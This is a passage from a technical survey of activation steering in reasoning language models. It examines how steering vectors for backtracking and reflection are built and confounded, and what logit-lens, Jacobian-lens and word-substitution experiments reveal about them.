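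h = z·d + context + noise

Here d is the direction that represents the behaviour. The number z is 1 if the model is committed to the behaviour at that point, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. Context covers the problem and the stage the model has reached, and noise is whatever remains. At execution points z is always 0. Taking averages and subtracting gives

v = p̄·d + (difference in average context) + (remaining noise)

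where p̄ is the average of p over the labelled points. If the contexts cancel, the vector contains p̄ times the direction that the researchers want. With SEAL's points, that is about a sixth of d.

A higher steering strength makes up for the vector's shorter length, but it also enlarges everything else in the vector. Suppose d is (1, 0) and the parts that fail to cancel add up to (0, 0.2). With p̄ = 0.167, the vector is (0.167, 0.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.64 with d. Scaling it up until the first component is 0.9 gives (0.9, 1.08), which has the same similarity. If the labelled points had p̄ = 0.9, the vector would be (0.9, 0.2), with a similarity of 0.98.

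### Two repairs and their results

A simple fix is therefore to keep only the points that score at least 0.8, which leaves 36 points with an average score of about 0.9. Zhuang and colleagues also tried weighting every point by its score, but this gained only 2.2 percentage points over SEAL, compared with 7.0 for the strict cut. So many points score near zero that, even with small weights, they still add a good deal of unwanted material.

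Their second repair targets the context term. They ran the model on the text of each question alone, averaged its activations, and found the four directions along which these averages varied most. They then removed those directions from the steering vector:

v′ = v − (the part of v that lies along the four directions)

To check that the directions carry question content, they trained a classifier to tell seven areas of mathematics apart. It was right 39% of the time when given the removed part and 25% when given the rest, compared with about 14% for guessing. The projection thus removes much of the subject matter but not all, and it would also remove any part of d that lies along the same directions.

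The table gives the MATH-500 results for the Qwen-1.5B model at two response length limits. The last two columns are averages at the higher limit.

| Method | Accuracy, 1,024 tokens | Accuracy, 4,096 tokens | Words | Reflection keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.182 | 0.608 | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| Prompt asking for less reflection | – | 0.672 | 1,116 | 24.3 |
| Vector made from that prompt | – | 0.610 | 1,604 | 39.4 |
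| SEAL | 0.426 | 0.734 | 1,103 | 10.3 |
| Content projection only | 0.442 | – | – | – |
| Stable points only | 0.496 | – | – | – |
| Both repairs | 0.504 | 0.784 | 1,008 | 10.7 |

At the higher limit, the model solved 25 more of the 500 problems with the repaired vector than with SEAL's. The same vector, without being re-extracted, also beat SEAL by 5 and 6 points on two other 1.5B models with the Qwen architecture. Zhuang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 using MATH-500 scores, so the improvement is probably slightly overstated. The gain over the unsteered model is even harder to interpret because this model's traces averaged 4,526 tokens in Chen and colleagues' greedy runs, which is more than the 4,096-token limit.

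Prompting for less reflection cut the keywords by 38% and raised accuracy by 6.4 points, about half of SEAL's gain, although Zhuang and colleagues describe reflection as a behaviour that resists instructions. The vector they made by subtracting activations without the instruction from activations with it failed. An instruction can evidently change how a model reasons without yielding a useful steering vector.

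### What the random controls reveal about the leftover part

It is unclear whether filtering helped by removing noise, because it also left fewer examples to average. Random noise in an average shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so an average over 36 points should contain about 3.9 times as much noise as one over 541. In the small example above, an uncancelled part of 0.2 would grow to nearly 0.8, and the filtered vector would have a similarity of 0.76 with d rather than 0.98, a much smaller improvement on 0.64.

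As a control, Zhuang and colleagues built five vectors, each from 36 points drawn at random from the 541, to check whether using fewer points helps by itself. At the lower token limit, accuracy averaged 0.425 with these vectors and was 0.426 with SEAL's vector, which uses all 541 points. If noise were the main problem, the random vectors should have done much worse, because by the same arithmetic their similarity with d would be about 0.2.

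The more likely cause is a difference in context that averaging over more points does not remove. Filtering would then help by raising the amount of d relative to this fixed difference. The subject of the question seems to be a small part of the difference, since projecting out question content gained only 1.6 points alone and 0.8 on top of filtering. The rest may come from other ways in which reflective and ordinary paragraphs differ, including their place in the trace and the words they start with. The stable points may also have some other property that happens to make a better steering vector.

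### Does a stable point show a mechanism?

The same kind of keyword rule labels the continuations and the original traces. A score of 0.9 therefore means that the model, given this text, writes a paragraph the rule labels nine times out of ten. An internal state of doubt could cause this, but so could a strong local cue. Cheng and colleagues' figures show that a sentence proposing an answer in the middle of a trace is one such cue. A distilled model could have copied the habit of writing such a paragraph after a proposed answer, without estimating whether the answer is right.

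Filtering might strengthen a token-level artefact. If the keyword comes at the very start of the continuation, the stable points are those where the model is most likely to write it. A higher probability requires a larger logit gap (2.2 for a 90% chance of "Wait" in a model with only two tokens), so a vector built from these points could suppress the keyword more cleanly. The keyword counts give a little evidence against this reading, since the repaired vector left slightly more reflection keywords than SEAL's (10.7 against 10.3) and still scored higher.

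Zhuang and colleagues also trained a classifier on the activations. Its confidence that a point was reflective averaged 0.942 for the stable points and 0.721 for those with scores below 0.2. This difference is inconclusive because the classifier, too, was trained on keyword labels and could be detecting the upcoming word.

The score can also be too low. A model in doubt might write "Wait" in two continuations out of ten and redo the last step without saying so in the other eight. That point would score 0.2 and drop out of the contrast set, although the doubt was there all ten times. All ten continuations start from the same activations because they share the same text, so z can't be 1 for some of them and 0 for others, as the phrase "committed with probability p" suggests. It makes more sense to think of the activation as containing more or less of d. The averages are unchanged if this amount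 equals p on average, but the difference between genuine and coincidental examples becomes one of degree.

A better test would block the keywords during regeneration and score each continuation by whether the model rechecks or revises its last step. If the same points were still stable, the cue would at least be prompting the model to reconsider, not just to produce a keyword.

### When the examples differ in their answer label

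Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a case where the word and the intended behaviour coincide almost perfectly. Their task is classification, not long reasoning. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis, writes a short justification, and answers "entailment" or "contradiction". For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice".

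Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions. To correct this, Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from contradiction problems only, subtracting the average activation of failures from that of successes. Every success ends in the word "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so the vector may capture better inference, a preference for one label, or both. They call this the label-outcome confound. The two groups also differ in their prompts, because Yuan and Vlachos obtained the successes by adding worked examples.

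Applying the vector only to problems whose answer was "contradiction" raised accuracy to 100%. To check whether this was a real repair, the cross-rule transfer test applies the same vector to related problems that the model already solves, with the same two labels to choose from. A real repair should leave these answers unchanged, but on 500 entailment problems, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% and false contradictions rose from 2 to 298.

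This result rules out a clean repair, but it does not show that the vector merely makes the model prefer a label. A vector that made the model treat every hypothesis as less plausible would also produce false contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos get stronger evidence by varying where they add the vector. Adding it only at the final label recovered all the contradictions, while adding it only during the written justification recovered none. The vector seems to affect the choice of label but not the reasoning before it.

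The paper's claim that no steering strength restores accuracy on contradictions without ruining it on entailments seems to conflict with its table of strengths, which lists 100% accuracy on the source benchmark for strengths from 0.25 to 1. The table's unsteered figure, 69.6%, matches the model's accuracy on both labels together, so the 100% figures appear to cover both labels too, and the vector appears to work without harm in that range. The collapse to 40.4% occurs at a strength of 1.5.

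Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, deliberately reversed a related confound, the model's existing preference between answers, again in question answering with short answers. They made two vectors, both by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for correct ones. The first used questions where the model gave the correct answer more probability, and the second used questions where it favoured the wrong one. In a two-dimensional projection, the vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, even though the labels had the same meaning in both cases. A vector meant to represent correctness had largely captured which answer the model already preferred. A projection can exaggerate how opposed two vectors are, but steering showed a matching effect. In one model, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers favoured wrong ones on questions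 where the model already leaned towards the wrong answer.

Contrast sets built with keywords have much the same weakness, with "Wait" in place of "contradiction". Cross-rule transfer would be less decisive for backtracking, because a vector that made a model backtrack on problems it had already solved correctly might be inserting a word or raising unwarranted doubt. Varying where the vector is added would help more. SEAL adds its vector only at paragraph breaks, where the model generates the first word of the next paragraph. Adding the same vector everywhere except at those breaks would show whether it can change the reasoning without acting directly on the choice of that word.

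## Readings of a vector in terms of the words it promotes

Before steering with a vector, researchers can check whether it directly boosts certain words by using the logit lens, which multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix. Ward and colleagues did this for a vector that strongly increases backtracking and found no direct boost for words like "Wait". This rules out the simplest explanation, that the vector increases backtracking by boosting such words directly, but it leaves other explanations open.

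### What the logit lens measures

The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. GPT-2 turns the activations of its last layer into token scores, and nostalgebraist applied the same calculation to the activations of earlier layers. The first layers gave nonsense or rough guesses, often just a word of the right part of speech. The guesses improved from layer to layer and often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer.

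With a steering vector, the calculation shows how the vector itself changes the scores. Suppose researchers add v at the last layer, and ignore normalisation. Each token's score then changes by the product of its row in the unembedding matrix with v. If this product is 2.5 for "Wait" and 0 for every other token, the probability of "Wait" goes from p to

p′ = p·e^2.5 / (p·e^2.5 + 1 − p)

Since e^2.5 is about 12.2, a 5% probability of the model writing "Wait" at such a point becomes 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.95), or about 39%.

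A token's probability depends only on the differences between its score and the other tokens' scores. A vector that raised every score by 2.5 would leave all the probabilities unchanged, and a vector that left the score for "Wait" alone but lowered every other score by 2.5 would also raise the probability of "Wait" from 5% to 39%. The reading for "Wait" therefore means little until we compare it with the readings for other tokens.

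Normalisation weakens the direct effect of vectors added in early layers. The model rescales the whole residual stream before computing the scores, so if later layers make the stream five times as long, the contribution of v to the score of "Wait" falls from 2.5 to 0.5. A contribution of 0.5 raises the probability of "Wait" from 5% to only 8%.

### The same effect with an empty reading

An example model has twenty tokens and two numbers per activation. The row for "Wait" is (1, 0) and the other nineteen rows are (0, 0). At an activation of (0, 0), every token has a score of 0 and a probability of 5%. Adding (2.5, 0) raises the probability of "Wait" to 39%, as in the last example, and the logit lens shows this plainly.

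Now suppose we add (0, 2) instead, at an earlier layer. Its product with the row for "Wait" is 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0, so the logit lens shows no link to "Wait" or to any other token. But if a later layer multiplies the second number by 1.25 and adds the result to the first, the activation becomes (2.5, 2), the score of "Wait" rises by 2.5, and its probability is again 39%. In a model without that later connection, the same vector would not affect the output.

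Real models carry information in forms that the lens doesn't show. The post on GPT-2 gives an example where the word "plasma" occurs twice in nearly identical sentences. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word appeared in the readings only in the very last layers. The model must have carried something about the first "plasma" up to that point. Nostalgebraist warned that the method shows only part of what is going on.

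### How Ward and colleagues built their vector

The reasoning model in this study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, wrote traces for 300 prompts in ten categories, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the reasoning model backtracked. Ward and colleagues then computed a difference of means against the full dataset, but they changed both the text position and the model from which they took the activations.

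They took the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence, which usually covers the start of the sentence before it. At that point the model hasn't written "Wait", and its next token is an ordinary word mid-sentence. This avoids recording activations right next to the keyword, as the contrast sets in the previous section did. The vector could still contain whatever is typical of sentences that precede a "Wait", such as the proposal of an answer. Vectors from this window steered better than vectors taken at the backtracking sentence.

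The other change was to use activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made the reasoning model. Ward and colleagues ran the base model over the reasoning model's traces and recorded its activations at layer 10 of 32. They also computed a vector from the reasoning model's activations on the same text.

Both vectors made the reasoning model write many more backtracking words and were about equally effective. Neither had this effect on the base model. Layer 10 was close to the best layer for both.

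The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. This is a close match, since unrelated directions in these models' 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. But both vectors come from the same tokens in the same traces, and the reasoning model started from the base model's weights, so vectors for many other contrasts, including ones unrelated to reasoning, would probably match about as well. The similarity shows that distillation left this direction largely in place, but not that the direction has a special role in backtracking.

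If the vector raised the score of "Wait" directly, it should do so in both models, because their unembedding matrices started out the same. The failure in the base model could still be consistent with this, since a base model may write "Wait" so rarely that nobody would notice the increase. If the probability starts at 0.01%, adding 2.5 to the score raises the probability only to 0.12%. It would be better to compare the change in the score of "Wait" in each model, which doesn't depend on the starting probability.

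### Comparisons with noise and other vectors

Perhaps any large disturbance makes a reasoning model backtrack. Ward and colleagues tested this by steering the reasoning model in five other ways:

- adding the average activation over all the text
- adding random Gaussian noise
- adding a multiple of each activation to itself, which makes it longer without changing its direction
- adding a vector built from sentences of deduction
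- adding a vector built from sentences that restate the problem

The backtracking vector raised the share of "wait" and "hmm" well above its level under any of the other five interventions. The paper doesn't report whether the six interventions were equally large, and larger interventions usually have larger effects. Still, the vectors for deduction and for restating the problem are useful comparisons, because they were computed from the same kind of traces with the same subtraction method.

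The slight rise in backtracking words under random noise is surprising because noise has no preferred direction. Ward and colleagues don't explain the effect, but the outputs they looked at were coherent and seemed to contain more backtracking.

One possible explanation is that noise causes small mistakes, which the model then detects. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports similar behaviour. When steering pushes Llama-3.3-70B off topic, the model sometimes interrupts itself with a phrase like "Wait, that's not right" and returns to the question. In 146 such episodes, internal features linked to self-correction were already active while the model was still off topic. Features linked to backtracking language became more active only as the correction approached, and peaked just after it began.

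If noise works this way in the distilled model too, the extra backtracking is a normal response to errors the researchers caused. Part of the backtracking vector's effect could arise the same way, since a strong push in any direction may cause errors. Checking whether the steps just before an extra "Wait" contain more mistakes than the same steps in unsteered traces would help test this.

### What the vector promotes directly

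To test whether their vector simply boosts certain words, Ward and colleagues computed a score:

s(v) = average, over the keyword tokens, of (that token's row in the unembedding matrix) · v

The calculation used the unembedding matrices of both models and covered vectors taken from every layer. The base model's vectors from early and middle layers, including the one from layer 10, had no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers scored highly but were worse at making the model backtrack.

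The second finding strengthens the first. If these vectors worked by boosting "Wait" directly, those with the highest scores should steer best, especially since they act close to the output, but the opposite happened. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) finds that a trained vector at the very end of a model acts directly on the output words, so a direct boost can be enough there. But a direct boost is a poor explanation of the vector from layer 10.

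The score has some weaknesses. Its keyword set contains every token that includes "wait" or "but" in any capitalisation, which, taken literally, would include "button" and "distribution". Averaging over many irrelevant tokens can hide a boost to the few that matter. If the set had 50 tokens and the vector raised two of them by 2.5, the average would be only 0.1. The set also leaves out "hmm", one of the two words that the steering experiments counted. And the formula doesn't compare the keywords with other tokens, so it would miss a vector that makes "Wait" more likely by lowering everything else. The high scores in later layers show that the measure can detect a boost, but a list of the tokens that the layer-10 vector promotes most would have been more convincing than an average.

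The pattern is different for short factual answers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and measured how often the logit lens gave the correct next token at each layer. In Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the lens never gave the correct token before layer 16 for any of the five kinds of question. Difference-of-means vectors had almost no effect when added at the middle layer and worked only in the late layers, where the lens could give the correct token. Across 24 simpler families of questions in each of five models, the lens's best accuracy predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91.

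The layer-10 backtracking vector is an exception to this rule, because it steers well even though the lens does not show it promoting any relevant words. Later layers must therefore produce much of its effect, though this does not show how they do so.

### Following a vector through the later layers

People often criticise the logit lens as unreliable in early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) says this is because the lens assumes every layer stores a concept along the direction that represents it at the output, although a layer can use whatever direction suits the next computation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this change in direction between layers representational drift, and reports that the lens gives no plausible predictions for some models.

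This criticism doesn't apply to the question of a direct boost, though, because the vector itself reaches the top of the model unchanged, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues spelled out. Drift matters only if we also take an empty reading to mean that the vector isn't about the word "Wait", which doesn't follow at layer 10, with 22 layers still to come.

Researchers at Anthropic describe a tool that takes the later layers into account in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer they compute

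J = average of ∂(final residual stream) / ∂(residual stream at this layer)

J is a matrix that describes how a small change at one layer affects the top of the model on average. The average is taken over a thousand prompts of ordinary text and includes the effect on later positions as well as on the current one. The Jacobian lens multiplies a vector by J before applying the unembedding matrix, which shows the words the vector tends to bring about by any route. In the model with twenty tokens, J has rows (1, 1.25) and (0, 1), so it turns (0, 2) into (2.5, 2). The Jacobian lens therefore shows a value of 2.5 for "Wait", which the logit lens does not show.

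Vectors of this kind exist in real models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to build vectors for 300 words in each of 19 language models, and added them about halfway through the layers. In 18 of the models, between 92% and 100% of the vectors made their word the most likely of 1,500 candidates. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, only 52% did so when added halfway through, but 98.7% did when added at 73% of the depth. A vector added in the middle of a model can thus promote one specific word, because the later layers convert the vector into a higher probability for that word.

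Nobody knows yet whether the vector found by Ward and colleagues is such a switch. A Jacobian lens for the reasoning model would help, but its readings might be unreliable at layer 10 of 32, since the readings at Anthropic were noisy in roughly the first third of the model. A high reading for "Wait" wouldn't settle the question, because a vector that changed the model's doubt about its approach would also make "Wait" more likely and produce the same reading. The other words in the reading would be more informative. If "mistake", "stuck" and "another" rose along with "Wait", that would suggest the vector represents a state with several consequences.

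Troitskii and colleagues took a similar route with a gradient, using the same pair of models at layer 15. They trained a network that breaks the activations into 32,768 features, each with its own direction, and estimated how much each feature contributes to the probability of "wait" just before the model writes it:

estimated contribution = (activity of the feature) × (direction of the feature · g)

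Here g is the gradient of the probability of the "wait" tokens. It passes through every layer above 15, so the estimate includes both direct and indirect effects. The 50 features that raised the probability most were largely active around backtracking, on tokens such as "wait" and "But". The 50 that lowered it most were more varied and included features active when the model restarted its reasoning or wrapped up.

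As with attribution patching, the estimate holds only for small changes. When Troitskii and colleagues steered strongly with the features that promote "wait", the text before the first "wait" became slightly longer, not shorter, which they attributed to oversteering. For a backtracking vector, subtracting the direct contribution from such an estimate would show how much of the effect passes through later layers, at least near zero steering strength. Ward and colleagues didn't make that calculation.

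### When "Wait" does appear in the reading

Some vectors do decode to "Wait". *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a vector for criticising a solution, taken from layer 29 of Qwen3-4B and layer 57 of a 32-billion-parameter distilled model. Its top tokens include "Nope", "Wait" and Chinese expressions for "but actually". Adding it made the models better at detecting errors on two benchmarks. Both layers are close to the output, where a model that has detected an error would already be producing the words to report it. The vector could combine the judgement that a solution is wrong with the words that express it, and we can't tell from the top tokens alone which part improves error detection.

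A vector can also decode to words that name a concept rather than to marker words. Cheng and colleagues found that a vector for confidence decoded to "flawless" in one direction and "questionable" in the other, while their vector for committing to an answer decoded to "However" and "But" in its negative direction. The confidence vector looks much more like an internal state, although it might still act mainly by changing words.

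A direction that stands for a word can also affect behaviour beyond producing that word. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* used the Jacobian lens on Qwen3.6-27B and found that a Chinese token meaning "what does it mean" appears internally when the model reads something ambiguous. Steering against that token's direction made the model miss the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and answer with nutrition facts. Another direction, for a token meaning "most likely", appeared before the model hedged. Steering against it made the model commit to one answer more often. A second model judged whether the first had committed, so that dropping the hedging words alone wouldn't count as a change in behaviour. Random directions had little or no effect.

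The same researchers found that when Qwen computed a least common multiple, the token "gcd" (greatest common divisor) appeared in the reading, but the direction for "gcd" had no causal effect. The model was still using the divisor. When the researchers used vectors built from examples to replace an internal value of 9 with 3, the answer for 27 and 90 changed from 270 to 810, which is the product of the two numbers divided by 3.

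### Counting "wait" to test for more than "wait"

Ward and colleagues counted "wait" and "hmm", but this count can't distinguish a vector that later layers convert into "Wait" from one that makes the model doubt its approach. Their comparison of the keyword with GPT-4o's labels gives a little more evidence because it covers several steering strengths, though they treat GPT-4o's labels as correct in the table.

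| Steering strength | Sentences with "wait" that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking | Backtracking sentences that contained "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% |

At higher strengths, "wait" became a less reliable sign of backtracking. Suppose steering doubled the number of sentences with "wait" from 100 to 200. At the rates for strengths 0 and 12, GPT-4o would label 63 of the original 100 as backtracking and 95 of the 200, so the 100 extra sentences would add only about 32. We would expect this if strong steering partly adds the word without the behaviour.

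But GPT-4o's labels aren't fully reliable. Ward and colleagues also read the sentences themselves and judged that about 83% of those picked out by the keyword were real backtracking. Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-4o had labelled backtracking sentences as something else, such as uncertainty. If steering produces more sentences that are hard to classify, the fall in the table could come from mislabelling. Having people judge steered and unsteered sentences separately, without knowing which were which, would show how much of the fall is real.

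The problem also arises outside backtracking. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* raises the possibility, which it calls the boring hypothesis, that the intervention in some of that paper's steering experiments may only make the model say or not say a certain word, and the word then changes what follows.

### One signal among several

If the vector corresponds to something the model uses without steering, its direction should be more active before natural backtracking than elsewhere. Ward and colleagues checked this by measuring how much of the direction each activation contained in unsteered traces. The direction was present across much of the text, including many places where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent.

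They conclude that the direction may be one of several signals that together lead the model to backtrack. For example, suppose a later layer adds up three signals, the first of which is this direction, and if the sum exceeds 3, raises the score of "Wait" by the excess. In ordinary text the signals might be 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2, so the score doesn't change even though the first signal is present. Elsewhere they might be 0, 2 and 2, and the model backtracks without the first signal. Adding 0.5 to the first signal in ordinary text has no effect, while adding 3 raises the sum to 5 and the score by 2.

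The example also fits their finding that the vector works at moderate strengths but not at small ones, which they take as a further hint that several signals combine. This is weak evidence, because softmax gives a similar pattern with a single signal. If "Wait" has a probability of 1%, raising its score by 0.5 increases the probability to 1.6%, which is easy to miss when counting how often the word appears, while raising the score by 2.5 increases it to 11%.

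In a shorter account of the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues suggest that the direction represents a concept upstream of backtracking, which the base model has learned to track but only the reasoning model has learned to use for backtracking. They don't know what the concept is. They looked into whether it was something like uncertainty but got no clear result, and they leave open whether the direction represents any single concept.

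This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is stronger for one half than the other. The steering results show that the reasoning model's later layers respond to the direction in a way that the base model's don't. It is much less certain that the reasoning model relies on this response without steering, because the direction doesn't line up well with natural backtracking. Distillation could have left the later layers with a sensitivity to the direction that rarely matters in practice. Removing the direction from unsteered traces and measuring how much backtracking remains would test this, though other signals could compensate. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model and describe their result as an existence proof, not a full account of backtracking.

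### Reflection followed from layer to layer

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, used the logit lens to follow the model's own activations up to the moment it writes "Wait". They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has 36, on 200 grade-school problems from GSM8K. They divide the layers into three stages:

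| Stage | Layers in the DeepSeek model | Layers in the Qwen3 model | What the readings show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent control | 8–15 | 11–22 | Words about how much to think, such as "detailed" or "concise" |
| Semantic pivot | 16–21 | 23–27 | Turning words such as "but" and "however", and concluding words such as "so" and "therefore" |
| Overt behaviour | 22–27 | 28–35 | "Wait" and similar words, rising until the model is likely to write them |

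For evidence of the control stage, Du and colleagues used pairs of prompts, one for a detailed reasoning process and one for a concise one, and decoded the difference between the activations. For the other two stages, they decoded the activation just before each "Wait", at 535 places in the DeepSeek model's traces and 1,553 in the other model's.

These readings limit what we can conclude from an empty reading at layer 10. In the DeepSeek model, "Wait" first entered the top 20 tokens at layer 21, three quarters of the way up, even though the model was about to write it. The vector from Ward and colleagues comes from less than a third of the way up a different model. If that model behaves similarly, almost any vector involved in producing "Wait" should give an empty reading there, including one with no other role.

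Readings alone can't show that one stage causes the next, so Du and colleagues also intervened. They added "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to the prompt, or they steered the control layers with the difference between the two kinds of activation. To measure the pivot stage they used a ratio:

balance = (average probability of turning words) / (average probability of concluding words)

Asking for detail moved the activations in the control layers towards the "detailed" direction, raised the balance in the pivot layers, and made reflection words more likely in the last layers. Asking for concision had the opposite effects. Steering had the same effects, and the balance changed steadily with the steering strength. In the DeepSeek model, the results also held when "Hmm" replaced "Wait", and on medical questions. Steering the control layers changed the length of the reasoning more reliably than steering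 other groups of layers.

The interventions show that one direction causally affects several readings between the steered layers and the output. Ward and colleagues didn't have this evidence. The vector changes the final score of "Wait" and also shifts the balance between turning and concluding words some layers earlier, as an internal state with several consequences might do.

The evidence for the middle step of the chain is weaker. Du and colleagues never changed the pivot layers separately, so the control layers might make "Wait" more likely by another route, and the shift towards "but" might be a side effect. They could test this by steering the control layers while holding the balance in the pivot layers at its unsteered value. If "Wait" still became more likely, the change in balance wouldn't be necessary for the effect.

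The word lists also overlap. In the DeepSeek model, "Wait", "But" and "Let" are both turning words and reflection words. Suppose turning and concluding words each have a total probability of 10% in a pivot layer, with "Wait" making up 2 points of the turning total. If steering raised only "Wait", to 6%, the balance would rise from 1 to 1.4 without any change in "but" or "however". Du and colleagues tracked the overlap in their unsteered readings, but the balance they report under steering includes the shared words.

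Du and colleagues also leave out two comparisons. They decoded activations only where the model was about to write "Wait". Words like "but" and "so" begin many sentences, so the pivot stage might occur before any new sentence and have little to do with reflection. They also don't report results for steering with random vectors, which would be a useful comparison because Ward and colleagues saw an effect from noise.

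Even if all three stages are confirmed, the direction in the control layers represents how much reasoning is requested in the prompt. A model can follow a request for detail by checking its work more often throughout, whether or not there is reason to doubt the last step. The steering results would then look the same. To connect the direction with doubt, researchers would have to show that activation along it rises after a mistake within a single trace, where the prompt is constant.

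## Experiments that replace the vector with words

Reading a vector through the unembedding matrix gives a guess about which words matter. Researchers can test the guess by leaving the vector out and typing the words into the text themselves. If a typed word brings most of the vector's benefit, the word is enough to explain most of the effect:

share explained = (score with the word − score with neither) / (score with the vector − score with neither)

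If a model scores 40 alone, 60 with the vector and 55 with the word, the word reproduces 15 points of the vector's 20-point gain, or 75%. The best result of this kind comes from vectors that raise accuracy in mathematics rather than from backtracking vectors, and researchers made the two kinds in different ways.

### Training a vector by reinforcement learning

Researchers can train a steering vector like any other weights, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, instead of computing it by subtracting averages. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at every layer of four models. Accuracy was close to that of full training, and sometimes higher. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 66.0% to 87.2% on GSM8K, the same score as with full training.

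With a vector at every layer, it is hard to tell which layer does what. For *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, revised in 2026, the same group trained a vector at one layer at a time, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and again in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each vector starts at zero, and training works much as it did for DeepSeek-R1, with 16 solutions to each problem and a reward for right answers. Each solution gets a training signal:

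advantage = (reward for this solution) − (average reward for all 16)

If four of the 16 solutions are right and a right answer earns 1, the average reward is 0.25, so right solutions get +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. Each update adjusts only the vector. This method uses no contrast set, so it avoids the problems of choosing one. But the reward depends only on the answer, so training may settle on any change that produces more right answers, including a trivial one.

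The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with random sampling (as in training) and with greedy decoding.

| Vector | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
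| Full training, no vector | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

### The last layer and the word "To"

In the Qwen model, the last-layer vector gains 15.1 points when sampling, just over half of the 29.5 that full training gains. No layer comes after it, so it changes only the token scores and can affect later reasoning only through the words the model writes as a result. It must therefore work by boosting some words directly, but which words it boosts still has to be found out.

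Under the logit lens, "To" was the vector's top token, with a cosine similarity of 0.37. The group then measured how the vector changed each token's probability on 1,000 problems. The probability of "To" rose most, and almost all of the rise came at the first token of the answer. The vector is the same at every position, but raising the score of "To" barely changes its probability where the word was already very unlikely, such as in the middle of an equation.

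Finally, they left the vector out and added "To" to the end of each prompt, so the model had to continue from it. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding. The group puts this at about 75% of the vector's gain. By the averages in the table, it is 66% to 73% with sampling and 72% to 79% with greedy decoding.

"To" is probably worth ten points because it starts a sentence like "To solve this problem, we first need to", which commits the model to working step by step, whereas other openings lead to worse solutions. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for this. It tested a partly updated model, which kept only one main component of the change that reinforcement learning had made to the weights. The original model was given the first few tokens of this model's solutions and finished them. Most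 of the gain came from the early part of the solution, where the model sets up the problem and picks a strategy.

The untrained Qwen model can also improve a lot for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding, with no vector or added word, raises its score by 10.5 points, about as much as adding "To" does. If a few badly sampled tokens can lower a model's score this much, a single good token can easily raise it. A model that already reasons at length might gain much less.

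The Llama results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. The last-layer vector gains 3.0 points with sampling, a fifth of the gain from full training, and isn't closely aligned with any single token (the highest similarity is 0.12, with "final"). The vector again changed probabilities mostly at the first token, where "Step" rose most. Adding "Step" to the prompt helped with both sampling and greedy decoding, and it beat the vector with greedy decoding. The group suggests that the vector, which acts at every position, also disturbs later steps. But the vector adds only 0.1 points with greedy decoding, so beating it is weak evidence that "Step" works well.

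Vectors trained on a second set of problems again promoted "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama, so these words aren't specific to the first set.

### The second-to-last layer

A vector added one layer earlier passes through one more block of the model, which gives it more ways to act. Leaving out the normalisation steps, the block turns the incoming residual stream X into Z:

Y = X + attention(X)

Z = Y + MLP(Y)

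MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is the feed-forward network. Z then goes to the unembedding matrix. The group took the trained vector and added it at three different points:

1. At X, where it normally goes. Attention, the MLP and the unembedding matrix all receive it.
2. At Y, the skip-attention test. Attention runs as if there were no steering, but the MLP and the unembedding matrix still receive the vector.
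3. At Z, the skip-layer test. Only the unembedding matrix receives it.

Any loss between the first and second runs comes from removing the vector from attention, and any further loss in the third run comes from removing it from the MLP.

In the Qwen model, adding the vector at Z gave roughly the same gain as the last-layer vector. Adding it at Y kept more than half of the full gain, and also including it in one attention head's values restored the rest. A head's queries and keys determine which earlier positions it reads, and its values are what it copies from them. Adding the vector to the queries or keys of any single head made little difference.

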